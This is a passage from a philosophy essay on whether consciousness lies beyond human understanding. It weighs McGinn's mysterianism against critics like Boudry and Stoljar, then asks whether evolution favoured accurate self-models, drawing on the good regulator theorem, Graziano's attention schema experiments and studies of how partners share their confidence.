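Many scientific theories have made sense and been false, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. So the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that a theory is true. Vlerick and Boudry argue that its absence is equally poor evidence that the truth is out of reach. They think that McGinn, who infers from our bafflement about consciousness that the true theory is beyond our reach, never considers that we might find that theory and still be baffled by it.

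Their main example is quantum superposition, which they describe as a particle being in two places at the same time. Quantum mechanics assigns a number called an amplitude to each way something can happen, and the square of the amplitude's size gives the probability. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel out. Suppose a particle can reach a detector through either of two slits, with an amplitude of 0.5 through one and −0.5 through the other. If either slit is closed, the particle reaches the detector 25% of the time. With both open, the amplitudes add to zero and it never gets there. It is very hard to imagine how opening another route could stop something from arriving, but anyone who can add and square numbers can calculate the right answer.

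Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Boudry and colleagues ask whether a mysterian would therefore call people cognitively closed to the quantum world. If the answer is yes, closure is compatible with having an extremely accurate theory, and being closed to consciousness would not sound so bad. If it is no, bafflement about consciousness is very weak evidence that people are closed to it. McGinn seems committed to answering no, because he accepts, as Vlerick and Boudry note, that people have access to the most counterintuitive theories of modern physics.

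True theories that nobody understands can differ in how useful they are. In an essay in The Conversation, Boudry suggests that a correct theory of consciousness might feel like the answer that a computer gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, which is 42. Nobody can do anything with that number, whereas physicists can derive thousands of results from quantum mechanics and check them. If people had only a sentence that happened to be true, and no idea what followed from it, it would be generous to call this representational access.

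### Aids in combination

Experience with quantum mechanics also suggests that imaginative understanding can grow. Boudry and colleagues report that beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts often know roughly what to expect before they calculate, and can sense that an answer is wrong without being able to say why. This intuition comes partly from comparisons with things they already understand, such as ordinary waves.

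Understanding one comparison can also help people understand another. The idea that the planets go round the Sun was hard to accept at first. Newton asked readers to imagine a cannon on a high mountain. The faster the ball leaves the cannon, the further it lands, and if it is fast enough it goes all the way round the Earth. Once orbits were familiar, Ernest Rutherford could use them as a model of the atom, with electrons in place of planets. Physicists later gave up his model, but teachers still use it as a step towards better ones.

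Boudry and colleagues think that aids of every kind build on one another like this. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into something people can see. Mathematical models and computers let climate scientists predict the behavior of systems too complex for anyone to hold in mind. A large group can also know what none of its members knows. For example, probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists detected in 2012. Because people can always add new aids and combine them with old ones, Boudry and colleagues see no point where knowledge has to stop growing. They compare other animals to adding machines, which can only add, and humans to general-purpose computers, which can run new programs.

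If science has limits, they expect progress to get slower and more expensive rather than stop suddenly. They also concede that some parts of reality may never have an adequate theory. But they argue that anyone who claims to know that consciousness is one of these parts, as McGinn does, would have to show that no possible combination of aids, including those not yet invented, could bring people any closer to understanding it.

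The demand is fair to the blocking version of the evolutionary argument, because that version holds that people cannot explain consciousness. Still, the fact that aids can be combined without end does not show that they can reach everything. Someone who starts with even numbers and can only add them together will produce new numbers forever and never get to seven. If McGinn is right about the concepts people start with, combining them could likewise never lead to an explanation of consciousness. But he still needs to show this, and he has no proof about concepts comparable to the proof that even numbers add up to even numbers.

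### What a mysterian can say

Physicists' successes may all involve one kind of concept. In a conversation with Shermer in *Mysterianism Redux*, McGinn returns to Nagel's claim that the only experiences people can form concepts of are the kinds they have. Concepts of objects are different, since nobody has to be cubical to have the concept of a cube. As McGinn explains it, Nagel's argument is that these two kinds of concept are too different for one to explain the other. Curved space-time and quantum amplitudes are strange, but understanding them, like understanding a cube, does not require any particular sensation. Physicists' progress from ordinary objects to amplitudes might therefore tell us little about whether anyone can explain experience in physical terms.

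This seems to me the mysterian's best answer, though it depends on Nagel's claim about concepts. People can have two very different concepts of the same thing. A child knows salt by its taste, and a chemist knows it as sodium and chlorine. The mysterian will reply that chemistry explains the salt but leaves out the taste.

Some philosophers make the point by saying that physics describes only structure. Stoljar's *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness* discusses Bertrand Russell's 1927 view that empirical research can reveal only the world's logical and causal structure. Russell thought some of the facts behind consciousness might be of another kind. Stoljar objects that we know many facts about fish, such as their pleasing symmetry, that do not seem to be about logic or causes. If we stretch "structure" to include the beauty of fish, less is left outside it that could explain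 experience.

A theory that nobody finds intelligible could remove the mystery, but only if it explained experience as well as predicting it. A formula that predicted exactly which experience goes with each brain state would be accurate and baffling, like quantum mechanics. But it would only be a perfect version of the catalogue that Levine and Chalmers thought would leave the hard problem unsolved. If someone could instead derive the feeling of pain from facts about the brain, step by step, as we derived the edges of a tesseract, that theory would close the explanatory gap even if its conclusion still seemed bizarre. Vlerick and Boudry are right that people don't need a feeling of understanding, but a true theory that only makes predictions would not solve the hard problem.

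In *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*, Alexey Pavlov (2024) defends McGinn against Boudry and his colleagues. He points out that calculations and experiments support the curvature of space-time, whereas philosophers have a collection of conflicting theories of consciousness. We have representational access to all of these theories, meaning that we can state them, but we have no way to tell which is true. Pavlov says that McGinn expects intuitive understanding to provide one. Ptolemy's astronomy is a reason to doubt that it would. But Pavlov has found a real difficulty, because experiments can test a theory's predictions about what people report but cannot easily decide between theories that make the same predictions and disagree about why there is experience at all.

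Pavlov also doubts that teamwork helps. He asks who in a research group is supposed to understand the solution if every member is closed to it. With the Higgs boson, somebody understood each part of the work. Collaboration works well for dividing up problems that are too big for one person, but McGinn thinks consciousness is a small problem of a type that human minds can't solve. If some part of the solution needed a concept that no human can form, adding colleagues would not help. Pavlov concedes that comparisons pose a greater challenge to McGinn's view. Like Dennett, he gives the example of computer programs, which people understand without thinking of them as heaps of electrical events.

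Man Without Qualities' *Colin McGinn* (2012) reproduces an essay in which McGinn describes human intelligence as a "local, contingent, temporal, practical and expendable feature of life on earth". He says mysterianism is just admitting this. In *Consciousness Demystified*, McGinn also mentions the thought that believing a dog's knowledge has limits is just biology, not mysterianism. On this view, people who think humans can extend their knowledge forever are making the surprising claim, so they are the ones who should be asked for proof.

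But like the comparison with dogs and owls, this is no evidence that the limits include consciousness, which is the claim McGinn's critics want him to support. Optimists who say that science will definitely explain consciousness also need an argument, and Boudry and colleagues are careful not to make that claim.

### Ignorance without closure

Stoljar defends a position that avoids both claims. He suggests that some type of physical fact relevant to consciousness is still unknown, and calls this the ignorance hypothesis. McGinn would agree with it, but he adds that human biology prevents people from ever learning the missing facts. Stoljar sees no need for this addition. He argues that to know people can never learn something, one would have to know where the limits of human knowledge are and that the thing lies beyond them, and nobody knows either.

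The hypothesis is meant to defuse an argument that consciousness cannot have a physical explanation:

1. We can conceive of a world that has all the same physical facts as ours but differs in its facts about consciousness. For example, it might contain exact physical copies of us that feel nothing, which philosophers call zombies.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. So the physical facts do not settle the facts about consciousness, and cannot fully explain them.

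Stoljar asks what "all the same physical facts" means in the first premise. If it includes undiscovered facts, then people who think they are conceiving of a zombie have left something out and may not be conceiving of one. If it includes only the known facts, the argument shows only that those facts do not settle the matter, which would not be surprising.

Stoljar's 2006 book illustrates the idea with a fable, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Imagination* retells. Intelligent slugs live on a mosaic of tiles shaped like triangles and slices of pie, and in places the slices form circles. The slugs can detect triangles and circles but not slices. Their philosophers realise that circles must be made of something that is not circular, but the only other tiles they know are triangles, which do not seem able to make a circle. The slugs are baffled, although there is nothing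 magical about circles. A slug that invented an instrument for detecting slices could solve the problem.

Some things have looked impossible to explain until people learned more. René Descartes argued that no purely physical being could use language intelligently, but he knew nothing about computation. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought the facts of chemistry were separate from those of physics because he did not know the quantum theory of how atoms bond.

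If Stoljar is right, we should not be surprised that nobody has explained consciousness, or infer much from the failure about the limits of human minds. His view also does not depend on claims about evolution, because people are ignorant of many things for many reasons, and we can believe that neuroscience is incomplete without a special theory of the brain's origins.

Stoljar is trying to show that the zombie argument has not ruled out a physical explanation of consciousness, and people can establish that without knowing what the explanation is. This answers the complaint that he is no help because he doesn't say what explains consciousness. He illustrates the complaint with an imagined man called Bill, who gathers an audience to hear his new theory and then tells them that he hasn't got one.

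A more serious objection is that the missing facts may not be the kind that would help. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that physicists understand the nature of ordinary matter under mild conditions very well, and the brain is ordinary matter. Stoljar replies that we understand the brain's mass and shape but not how consciousness depends on it. Everyone agrees with that, including people who think we already have all the physical facts but have failed to see how they fit together, so our failure to understand this is not much evidence that a fact is missing.

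The review of Stoljar's book argues that if the missing facts are ordinary scientific ones, like those Descartes and Broad lacked, it is hard to see how learning them would make zombies inconceivable. Computation and chemical bonds concern what things do and what causes what, and explaining what things do was supposed to leave experience out. McGinn and Russell at least proposed that the missing facts were of an unfamiliar kind. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consciousness and Its Objects*, a review of one of McGinn's books, describes a more general objection, that ignorance is irrelevant and philosophers may as well argue as if they already had all the facts.

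That objection goes too far, because Broad would have been wrong to argue about chemistry as if he had all the facts. But the review of Stoljar's book is right that Broad's case is only a partial guide. I think the ignorance hypothesis is more plausible than cognitive closure, mainly because it claims less. It would be even more plausible if someone could roughly describe what sort of fact might be missing.

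Like Wallace and Pinker, Stoljar and his critics do not question the premise that human ancestors had no use for understanding experience. Those ancestors had no use for quantum mechanics, but they had to deal with their own minds every day.

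## What a useful model of one's own mind has to get right

A woman collecting shellfish while her small child plays near the water has to notice when her attention drifts from the child. A hunter who sees a shape in the grass at dusk has to judge whether he is sure enough to throw his spear or should look again. Both have to keep track of something in their own minds, and people who did this well probably had more surviving children. So natural selection may have given humans some accurate knowledge of their own minds.

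As a reply to the evolutionary argument, the idea runs roughly like this:

1. A brain has to control its own activity, for example by directing attention, and doing this well helps its owner to survive and reproduce.
2. A brain controls its own activity better if it has a self-model, a representation of that activity that it can use to predict and control it.
3. A self-model helps only if it is accurate.
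4. So selection favoured brains with accurate self-models.
5. An accurate self-model would let people understand how their brains give rise to experience.
6. So selection favoured an ability to understand consciousness.

The reply needs step 5. Without it, the argument shows only that our ancestors benefited from some self-knowledge, which a mysterian can accept. The potter with the burnt hand knew that it hurt and rested it, but she had no idea how a hand could produce pain.

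### The good regulator theorem

People sometimes support Step 2 with a mathematical theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well has to contain a model of it. They hoped this would give brain science a theoretical basis, because neurophysiologists would know that the brain contains models and could look for them.

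A heater that has to keep a room at a steady temperature is a regulator. The room's temperature depends on the weather and the heater's setting. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more evenly spread. If the room is warm on 60% of days and cold on 40%, the entropy is about 0.97 bits. At 70% and 30%, it falls to about 0.88 bits.

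Suppose that a heater with the lowest possible entropy sometimes uses the high setting on frosty days and sometimes the low one. If the two settings led to different temperatures, the heater could use the one that leads to the more common temperature more often. The temperatures would then be less evenly spread and the entropy would fall, but it was already as low as possible. So all the settings that the heater uses on frosty days must lead to the same temperature, and it might as well always use one of them. Repeating this for every kind of weather produces an equally good heater with one fixed setting for each kind. Conant and Ashby call it the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model of the weather because of this fixed correspondence.

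The theorem is much weaker than its title. It allows an equally good heater that switches at random between two settings with the same effect, and such a heater is not a model even in Conant and Ashby's sense. They acknowledge this, but reply that the optimal regulators that are not models are "all unnecessarily complex". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth as saying that the paper may have the most misleading title he has ever seen in mathematics. Another online post, *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, reproduces an unanswered request for a rigorous proof, in which the writer notes that researchers have cited the result 1,317 times.

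The word "model" also means very little here. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. The simplest successful golfer always holds the putter at the same angle, say 63 degrees. Because that angle never changes, it is trivially a function of the hole's position, so by the theorem's standard it is a model of where the hole is. Control engineers later proved stricter versions of the theorem, and Thobani argues that these fail too. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring tracks the height of the ground under the wheel closely enough to meet their definition, although the spring predicts nothing. He proposes that a real model must make predictions an agent can use to guide its behaviour. Step 2 of the reply needs a model of that kind.

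*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats the complaints about the theorem's loose definitions and doubtful proof, and researchers have tried to replace the theorem with a better one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, define a good regulator as one that can keep things within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as its sensors register changes. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's way of describing the system. The theorem also covers organisms that regulate themselves, but the model it attributes to them is of their environment. An animal that keeps its temperature steady has, in this sense, beliefs about the weather, but the theorem does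 not imply that it has any about itself.

Some writers have used the original theorem to argue that sophisticated machines must be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that this confuses a requirement for good control with a guarantee of experience, since a thermostat meets the requirement and nobody thinks it is conscious. The reply to the evolutionary argument avoids that mistake but still needs evidence that real brains model themselves, because the mathematics does not prove that they must.

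### When to act and when to look again

The hunter needs to judge how sure he is, which is one reason to expect self-models. This judgment is a form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes.

Suppose that hitting an antelope gains the hunter 10 units of food and that a wasted throw loses him 5, because the spear may break. Looking again loses him 1, because the animal may leave, but he then knows what the shape is. If *p* is the probability that the shape is an antelope, throwing at once gains him 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) units on average. Looking first gains him 10*p* − 1, since he then throws only at antelopes. So he should throw at once if *p* is above 80%, look again if it is between 10% and 80%, and otherwise walk on.

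A hunter does better when his confidence matches how often he is right. If he feels 90% sure in situations where he is right only 60% of the time, he will throw at once and average 4 units, when he could have averaged 5 by looking again. Over a lifetime of hunting, that difference could matter to his children. People also benefit from telling one another how sure they are, which may have been a separate reason for selection to favour accuracy.

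But the hunter needs only one number from his own mind, his confidence. The calculation would be the same whether that confidence came from the firing rate of some group of neurons or from a mechanism nobody has thought of yet.

### Graziano's attention schema

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, has the most developed theory of what a brain's self-model contains. It starts from attention, the process by which signals in the brain compete and a few come to dominate. When the woman on the beach attends to her child, signals about the child grow stronger and have more influence on what she does next.

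The brain has a similar model of the body, called the body schema, which it uses to control movement. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain also builds a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to control where attention goes. They add that this model leads the brain to conclude that it has subjective experience. Graziano uses this second claim to argue that experience is not what it seems, but the brain could model its attention even if he is wrong about that.

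People are usually aware of what they attend to, so a driver who says that she never saw a road sign probably was not attending to it. But in the laboratory, researchers can show people images that attract their attention without their being aware of them. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) reviews experiments in which people in this situation lost control of their attention. They could not keep it on the image when that would have helped with their task, and they could not suppress it when the image was a distraction.

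Graziano's theory predicts this, because if awareness comes from the brain's model of attention, losing awareness should mean losing control of attention. But other theories predict it too. If awareness makes information available for planning in general, people will be bad at planning how to respond to things they are unaware of, whether or not their brains contain a model of attention.

Wilterson and Graziano therefore tested whether such a model helps, using a small artificial neural network. They trained it to catch a falling ball with a paddle on a grid of ten by ten pixels. At every step, each pixel had a 50% chance of turning black, which hid the ball, except inside a movable window of three by three pixels that stayed clear. This window represented attention. A second grid, the attention schema, showed the network where its window was.

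After 150,000 practice games, the network scored about 3.5 out of 5 for keeping the window on the ball and about 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. When the researchers left the second grid blank from the start, the tracking score reached only about 0.4. The clear patch in the noise showed where the window was, so in principle the network could have tracked the ball without the second grid. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network, or one with more practice, might have learned to do so.

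The experiment shows that information about one's own attention can be useful even when it could be worked out another way. It is weaker evidence about whether a brain would come to build such a model, because the researchers supplied this one ready-made. To address that question, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave a similar network a black square on a second grid and let the network decide how to move it. The network learned to move the square in a way that carried information about the network's window. A separate network could work out the window's position 81% of the time from the square and the noisy screen together, compared with 60% from the screen alone.

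The researchers had made the square the same size as the window, started it in the same place and allowed it to move only straight or diagonally down, so part of the result comes from their design. Even so, the square did not copy the window exactly. Piefke and colleagues also trained a network with an exact copy, and it tracked the ball no better, scoring 3.73 out of 4 against 3.74. The square was most useful at middling levels of noise, where the window's position is harder to make out than when every pixel outside it is black.

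These results support step 2 of the reply and weaken step 3. A self-model helped the network, but a rough one helped as much as a perfect one, so selection for control might produce accuracy only up to a point.

Other researchers have tested whether a model of one's own attention helps with understanding others. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, reported preliminary gains from such a model among artificial agents that had to coordinate. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks of the type behind modern chatbots to sort images. The networks that also learned to predict their own attention were better at telling another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, and their own patterns were easier for other networks to recognise.

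Farrell and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which networks became simpler and more regular as they learned to predict the activity of their own inner layers, probably because simple activity is easier to predict. If brains respond to selection in the same way, they could develop accurate self-models partly by becoming easier to model, which would not require them to understand anything complicated.

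### What extra detail costs

The woman on the beach shows why selection might stop at a rough self-model. Suppose her attention drifts away from her child ten times a day, and each drift she fails to correct in time lowers her fitness by 2 units on average, including the small risk of a disaster. With no self-model, she misses four of the ten. A coarse model, which tracks only what she is attending to and how strongly, reduces this to one. A detailed model also tracks which groups of neurons are suppressing which others, and reduces the average to 0.8. The energy needed to run the coarse model lowers her fitness by 1 unit a day, and the energy for the detailed one lowers it by 10.

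| | Drifts missed per day | Cost of missed drifts | Cost of running the model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-model | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Coarse model | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Detailed model | 0.8 | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |

The extra detail saves 0.4 units but uses 9, so she is better off with the coarse model. She would be better off with no self-model than with the detailed one. The detailed model would beat the coarse one only if it used less than 1.4 units in total.

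The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Once she knows that her attention is on the shellfish, knowing how it got there hardly helps her move it back. But adding detail to the model would keep requiring more neurons, because tracking billions of them would take a great many. A model that took a second to update might also be too slow to help the child.

This is the argument from thrift again, and as before it applies only to a model that the brain has to run all day. A theory of attention that somebody works out once and writes down takes no effort to keep up to date, and people can share it. So the example explains why nobody is born with detailed knowledge of their own brain, but it does not show that people can't acquire it.

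### What the coarse model leaves out

Selection keeps a fact in the coarse model if knowing it would change what the brain does next. The model therefore includes what the woman is attending to, because if it is the shellfish, she should look up. It also includes how strongly she is attending, because a glance at the child is not enough when the tide is coming in. It leaves out the mechanism of attention, because knowing it would not change what she should do. One of Levine's aliens, with valves in place of neurons, could use exactly the same model and would be just as right to look back at the child.

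*Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) compares the brain's knowledge of attention with its knowledge of an arm. A man with his eyes closed can correctly report that his arm is about a metre long, has a joint in the middle and is up in the air, but he can't report anything about its muscles or blood vessels. Graziano thinks the same is true of attention. It operates through competition between neurons, but he sees "no evolutionary pressure for the brain to know about neuronal competition". The brain's model instead represents attention as a mind taking hold of something, which is accurate enough for keeping track of attention.

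The model omits some features of the brain. Neurons could in principle have detected the complicated patterns of blood flow in the brain, but nobody can notice these patterns by introspection, presumably because nobody's ancestors needed to. Graziano concludes that having something in one's brain is not enough for knowing about it.

This gives McGinn's premise about introspection a biological explanation that he did not provide. If people introspect by consulting a self-model that selection built for control, that model will not contain the property that links brain to experience unless knowing it would have helped with control. The explanation does not support McGinn's claims about perception and inference, because neither depends on the self-model.

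Step 5 of the reply is therefore doubtful, and adding detail to the woman's model would not help. With the more detailed model, she would know which neurons were suppressing which others, but knowing this mechanism would not solve the hard problem.

### Missing information that nobody misses

A model can leave something out without being wrong about it. A map of an underground railway leaves out the hills, but passengers don't conclude that the city is flat, because they know what kind of map it is. People don't know this about their models of themselves. Two writers give this as their main reason for distrusting what people believe about their own minds.

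The Canadian novelist and philosopher Scott Bakker calls his view the Blind Brain Theory. Peter Hankins, on his blog Conscious Entities, describes how Bakker developed it in 2015 through a story about aliens. Evolution would have equipped the aliens to find food and mates and to avoid predators. They would probably also be social, and good at working out one another's motives without access to what goes on inside one another's heads. If they turned this ability on themselves, they would get useful answers but have no idea how they had reached them. Hankins compares this to catching a ball, which most people do well without being able to say how.

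Bakker claims that metacognition evolved for practical tasks like these and fails when people use it to build a theory of the mind. People don't notice the failure, because the brain has no information about what is missing. He illustrates this with Aristotle, who argued that if the Earth moved, the stars should seem to change position relative to one another, as trees do for someone travelling past them. They don't, so Aristotle concluded that the Earth stands still. His reasoning was good, but he had no way to know that the stars are too far away for the naked eye to detect the shift. According to Bakker, people who look inward and find no mechanism make the same mistake. They take a gap in their information for a fact about the mind, and conclude that the mind can't be a mechanism.

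One of the blog's readers objected that if people aren't built to analyse how they think, Bakker can't know that his own theory is right. Bakker answered that this is like saying people can never discuss the nature of stars because the naked eye can't discover it. He wrote that "metacognition, like the human eye, needs help." This is a good answer, and it separates him from McGinn. Astronomers eventually measured the shift that Aristotle could not see, and Bakker expects science to correct people's picture of themselves in much the same way, although he thinks the results will be disturbing.

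Bakker's theory is less convincing as an account of which mistakes people make. Missing information explains why introspection reveals no neurons, but not why people would conclude that the mind isn't physical. The surveys of ordinary people found mixed opinions on this, and most of Díaz's participants accepted that pain is brain activity. If missing information misled everyone in the way Bakker describes, it should have misled more of them.

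The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers a more specific account of why people don't notice the gaps. In his 2003 book *Being No One*, he argues that people do not experience their brain's model of themselves as a model. He calls the model transparent because people look through it as they would a clean window, without seeing the glass. They cannot introspect on the earlier stages of processing that built the model, so they feel that they are in pain, not that their brains are representing a self in pain.

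Metzinger gives an evolutionary reason for this. An ancestor who met a wolf needed to represent that a wolf was there, but also representing that a wolf-representation was active in the brain would not have helped. It would have taken more time and energy, just as the detailed model did for the woman on the beach. Transparency avoided this extra work and was usually harmless.

A mistaken self-model may also be very hard to correct. Someone who has lost an arm can know that it is gone and still feel it, because this knowledge does not correct the body schema, the brain's model of the body. If self-models in general behave like this, people might learn exactly how the brain represents experience and still find it unbelievable that the explanation is about their experience.

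But the person with the phantom arm knows that the arm is gone. In Boudry and colleagues' terms, transparency threatens imaginative understanding of consciousness far more than representational access. Neuroscientists discovered the body schema even though nobody can see their own as a model, and transparency gives no reason to think they could not do the same for the rest of the self-model.

### Did selection favour self-knowledge at all?

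Bakker and Metzinger accept that brains evolved to model themselves, but the philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts this, at least for knowledge of one's own thoughts. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have no special faculty for detecting their own judgements and decisions. They work out what they think much as they work out what other people think, by interpreting evidence such as their behaviour, circumstances and inner speech. On his view, selection favoured the ability to read other people, and self-knowledge is a by-product.

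Part of his evidence is that people misreport their own reasons without noticing. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of several pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to choose those further to the right. When asked why, they talked about quality and denied that position had influenced them. This is easier to explain if they were guessing at their reasons, as an onlooker would, than if they had a reliable inner sense for them.

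Carruthers also argues that the hunter could apply his 80% threshold without any belief about his own confidence. Some monkeys and dolphins choose to skip a difficult test when they are likely to fail it, and many psychologists think this shows that the animals know how sure they are. But an animal could do this without representing its own state of mind. A faint shape in the grass might cause a weak urge to attack, and a weak urge might make the animal look again. The hunter's threshold would then be built into how he reacts to shapes.

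That is a serious objection to step 4, but it doesn't undermine everything the reply relies on. The stockings example shows that people are bad at knowing what caused a choice, whereas the woman on the beach needs to know only where her attention is. Carruthers's doubts concern thoughts more than sensations, because he thinks people have much more direct access to what they see and feel. A by-product can also be accurate. If people learned to judge others' attention and confidence correctly, the same skill might work well on themselves, even though selection never favoured it for that purpose.

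### What survives of the reply

The reply does establish a modest version of step 4. People are probably fairly reliable about their own minds where mistakes would have been harmful and the brain could easily correct them. That covers whether something hurts and how badly, what one is attending to, and roughly how sure one is. If the potter had wrongly believed that her hand no longer hurt, she might have gone back to work too early and damaged it further. A wrong belief about what pain is would have done her no harm, so there was no selection pressure to correct it.

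This is compatible with the evolutionary argument's second premise, because people can know their own states without being able to explain them. But it rules out a broader claim that people sometimes infer from the premise, that our ancestors gained nothing from accurate beliefs about their own minds.

It also gives researchers a reason to trust people's reports of how much a burn hurts and to use them as data alongside the physical data McGinn has in mind. McGinn could answer that a report is itself a physical event, and that a full account of the nerves and muscles involved in speech would explain, without mentioning the pain, why the potter said her hand hurt.

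## What telling others about experience requires

When the potter burnt her hand, she told her sister, who fetched cold water. Knowing about her own pain would have helped the potter even if she had lived alone. But human ancestors lived in groups, where it also paid to know what other people felt and to let them know what one felt oneself. This gives people who doubt the evolutionary argument another reply:

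1. People who can tell what others feel and think, and who can report their own states, do better than people who can't.
2. They can do this only if they share fairly accurate concepts of those states.
3. So selection favoured shared, fairly accurate concepts of experience.
4. People with such concepts can work out how brains give rise to experience.
5. So selection favoured an ability to understand consciousness.

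Most of the evidence concerns the first three steps. Whether it also supports step 4 depends on how much people have to know about an experience to talk about it.

### Reading others by one's own case

The idea that selection favoured self-knowledge because it helps in predicting other people goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. In *Nature's Psychologists* (1977), he argued that the other members of its group are the most important part of a social animal's surroundings and the hardest to predict. He proposed introspection as the solution, because an animal that can observe its own mind can work out by analogy what others will do.

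Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness*, presented the idea as a "just-so story" about ancestors with clever brains and "blank minds", who acted hungry or afraid without feeling hunger or fear. They could still have predicted behaviour from the outside, as behaviourist psychologists do, by noticing that someone who has not eaten for five hours tends to look for food. But this method was too slow once they began to hunt and gather in cooperative groups, where success depended on seeing through rivals and choosing allies. A new kind of person had an advantage because she could draw on her own feelings. She had often felt hungry just before going to the larder, so when she saw someone else there, she inferred that he was hungry too. Humphrey compares her to someone who knows that a fire in her own hearth makes her chimney smoke, and so infers that there is a fire in the house across the road when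 she sees smoke rising from it.

The method works only if people are alike, which is a reasonable assumption for hunger and fear. It also requires some accuracy, because someone who confused her own hunger with fear would misread everyone else. So the story supports steps 1 to 3 but does little to support step 4. A hungry person learns that something in her makes her look for food and goes away when she eats, which is all she needs to predict her neighbour. She could learn the same about one of Levine's aliens, whose hunger depends on valves. She doesn't see the mechanism behind her hunger, so Humphrey is misleading when he likens the introspecting person to an astronomer who has found a way to look directly at the cogwheels that move the stars. He claims only a "limited" correspondence, though, between the workings of the conscious mind and those of the brain.

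Humphrey's story also may not be about experience. An animal could detect that it was in a food-seeking state, and use this to predict what others will do, whether or not the state felt like anything. Humphrey does not separate detecting a state from feeling it. He notes that some people would call his subject self-consciousness, but adds, "what other kind of consciousness there is I do not know". He has explained why brains would evolve to monitor themselves, which is one of the easy problems in Chalmers's division.

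Peter Carruthers thinks that people know their own thoughts by interpreting themselves as they interpret others. He would reverse the order, so that people could read others' minds before their own. The reply can still hold, because both accounts give people concepts suited to predicting behaviour.

### Telling a partner how sure you are

In Humphrey's account, a person could introspect and keep her discoveries to herself. Animals that skip tests they are likely to fail do not seem to need words or conscious thought to do so, yet people can also think and say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) explain why people talk about their mental states as well as using them.

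Shea and colleagues argue that a brain can learn automatically which of its own signals to trust, but has no access to the signals in another brain. Two people who hunt together therefore need a way to tell each other how reliable their signals are. On this view, explicit metacognition, the kind that people can put into words, exists to coordinate people. Its main job is to let a hunter who has seen a rabbit tell his companion how good a view he has of it, rather than to help the companion work out that he has seen it.

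Shea and colleagues are fairly confident that explicit metacognition helps people coordinate. They suggest, more tentatively, that it evolved for this purpose, and they describe the evidence as limited. They decline to speculate about how this relates to the origin of consciousness.

The best evidence that reports of confidence help comes from an experiment in which pairs of people looked for a faint signal. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed both partners two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display had six striped patches in a circle, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each partner privately chose a display. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, with no time limit, according to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, a later paper on this research.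 Then both learned the correct answer.

Bahrami and colleagues measured sensitivity by how quickly a person's answers improved as the difference in contrast grew. In the first experiment, with 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivities, the pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better members. To find out what the partners were telling each other, the researchers compared four possibilities. If the partners' sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, each possibility predicts a different sensitivity for the pair:

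- **They share only their answers** and in effect toss a coin when they disagree. The pair's sensitivity is the average, (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2.
- **They share only their answers but learn from the results whom to follow.** The pair does as well as its better member.
- **They share their confidence**, meaning how likely each thinks they are to be right. The pair's sensitivity is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.
- **They share the strength of their impression and its reliability separately.** The pair's sensitivity is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²).

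The formula for sharing confidence can be derived by assuming that each person's impression of the contrast is right on average but varies randomly from trial to trial, and that their confidence is the strength of the impression divided by the size of this variation. The partners add up their confidence, counting it as positive for one display and negative for the other, and choose the display the total favours. The signal in the total is proportional to the sum of the two sensitivities. Each partner also adds random variation, which has size 1 because of the division. The two variations are independent and partly cancel, so their combined size is √2 rather than 2. Dividing the signal by this combined variation gives (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

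If the better partner has a sensitivity of 1, the four possibilities predict the following for the pair:

| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Coin toss | Follow the better partner | Share confidence | Share impression and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Two equally good observers who share their confidence should do 41% better than either would alone. But if one is only a fifth as sensitive as the other, the pair should do 15% worse than its better member. The pair does exactly as well as its better member when the weaker partner's sensitivity is about 0.41 of the stronger one's. This fraction, *r*, is the solution to (1 + *r*)/√2 = 1, which is √2 − 1.

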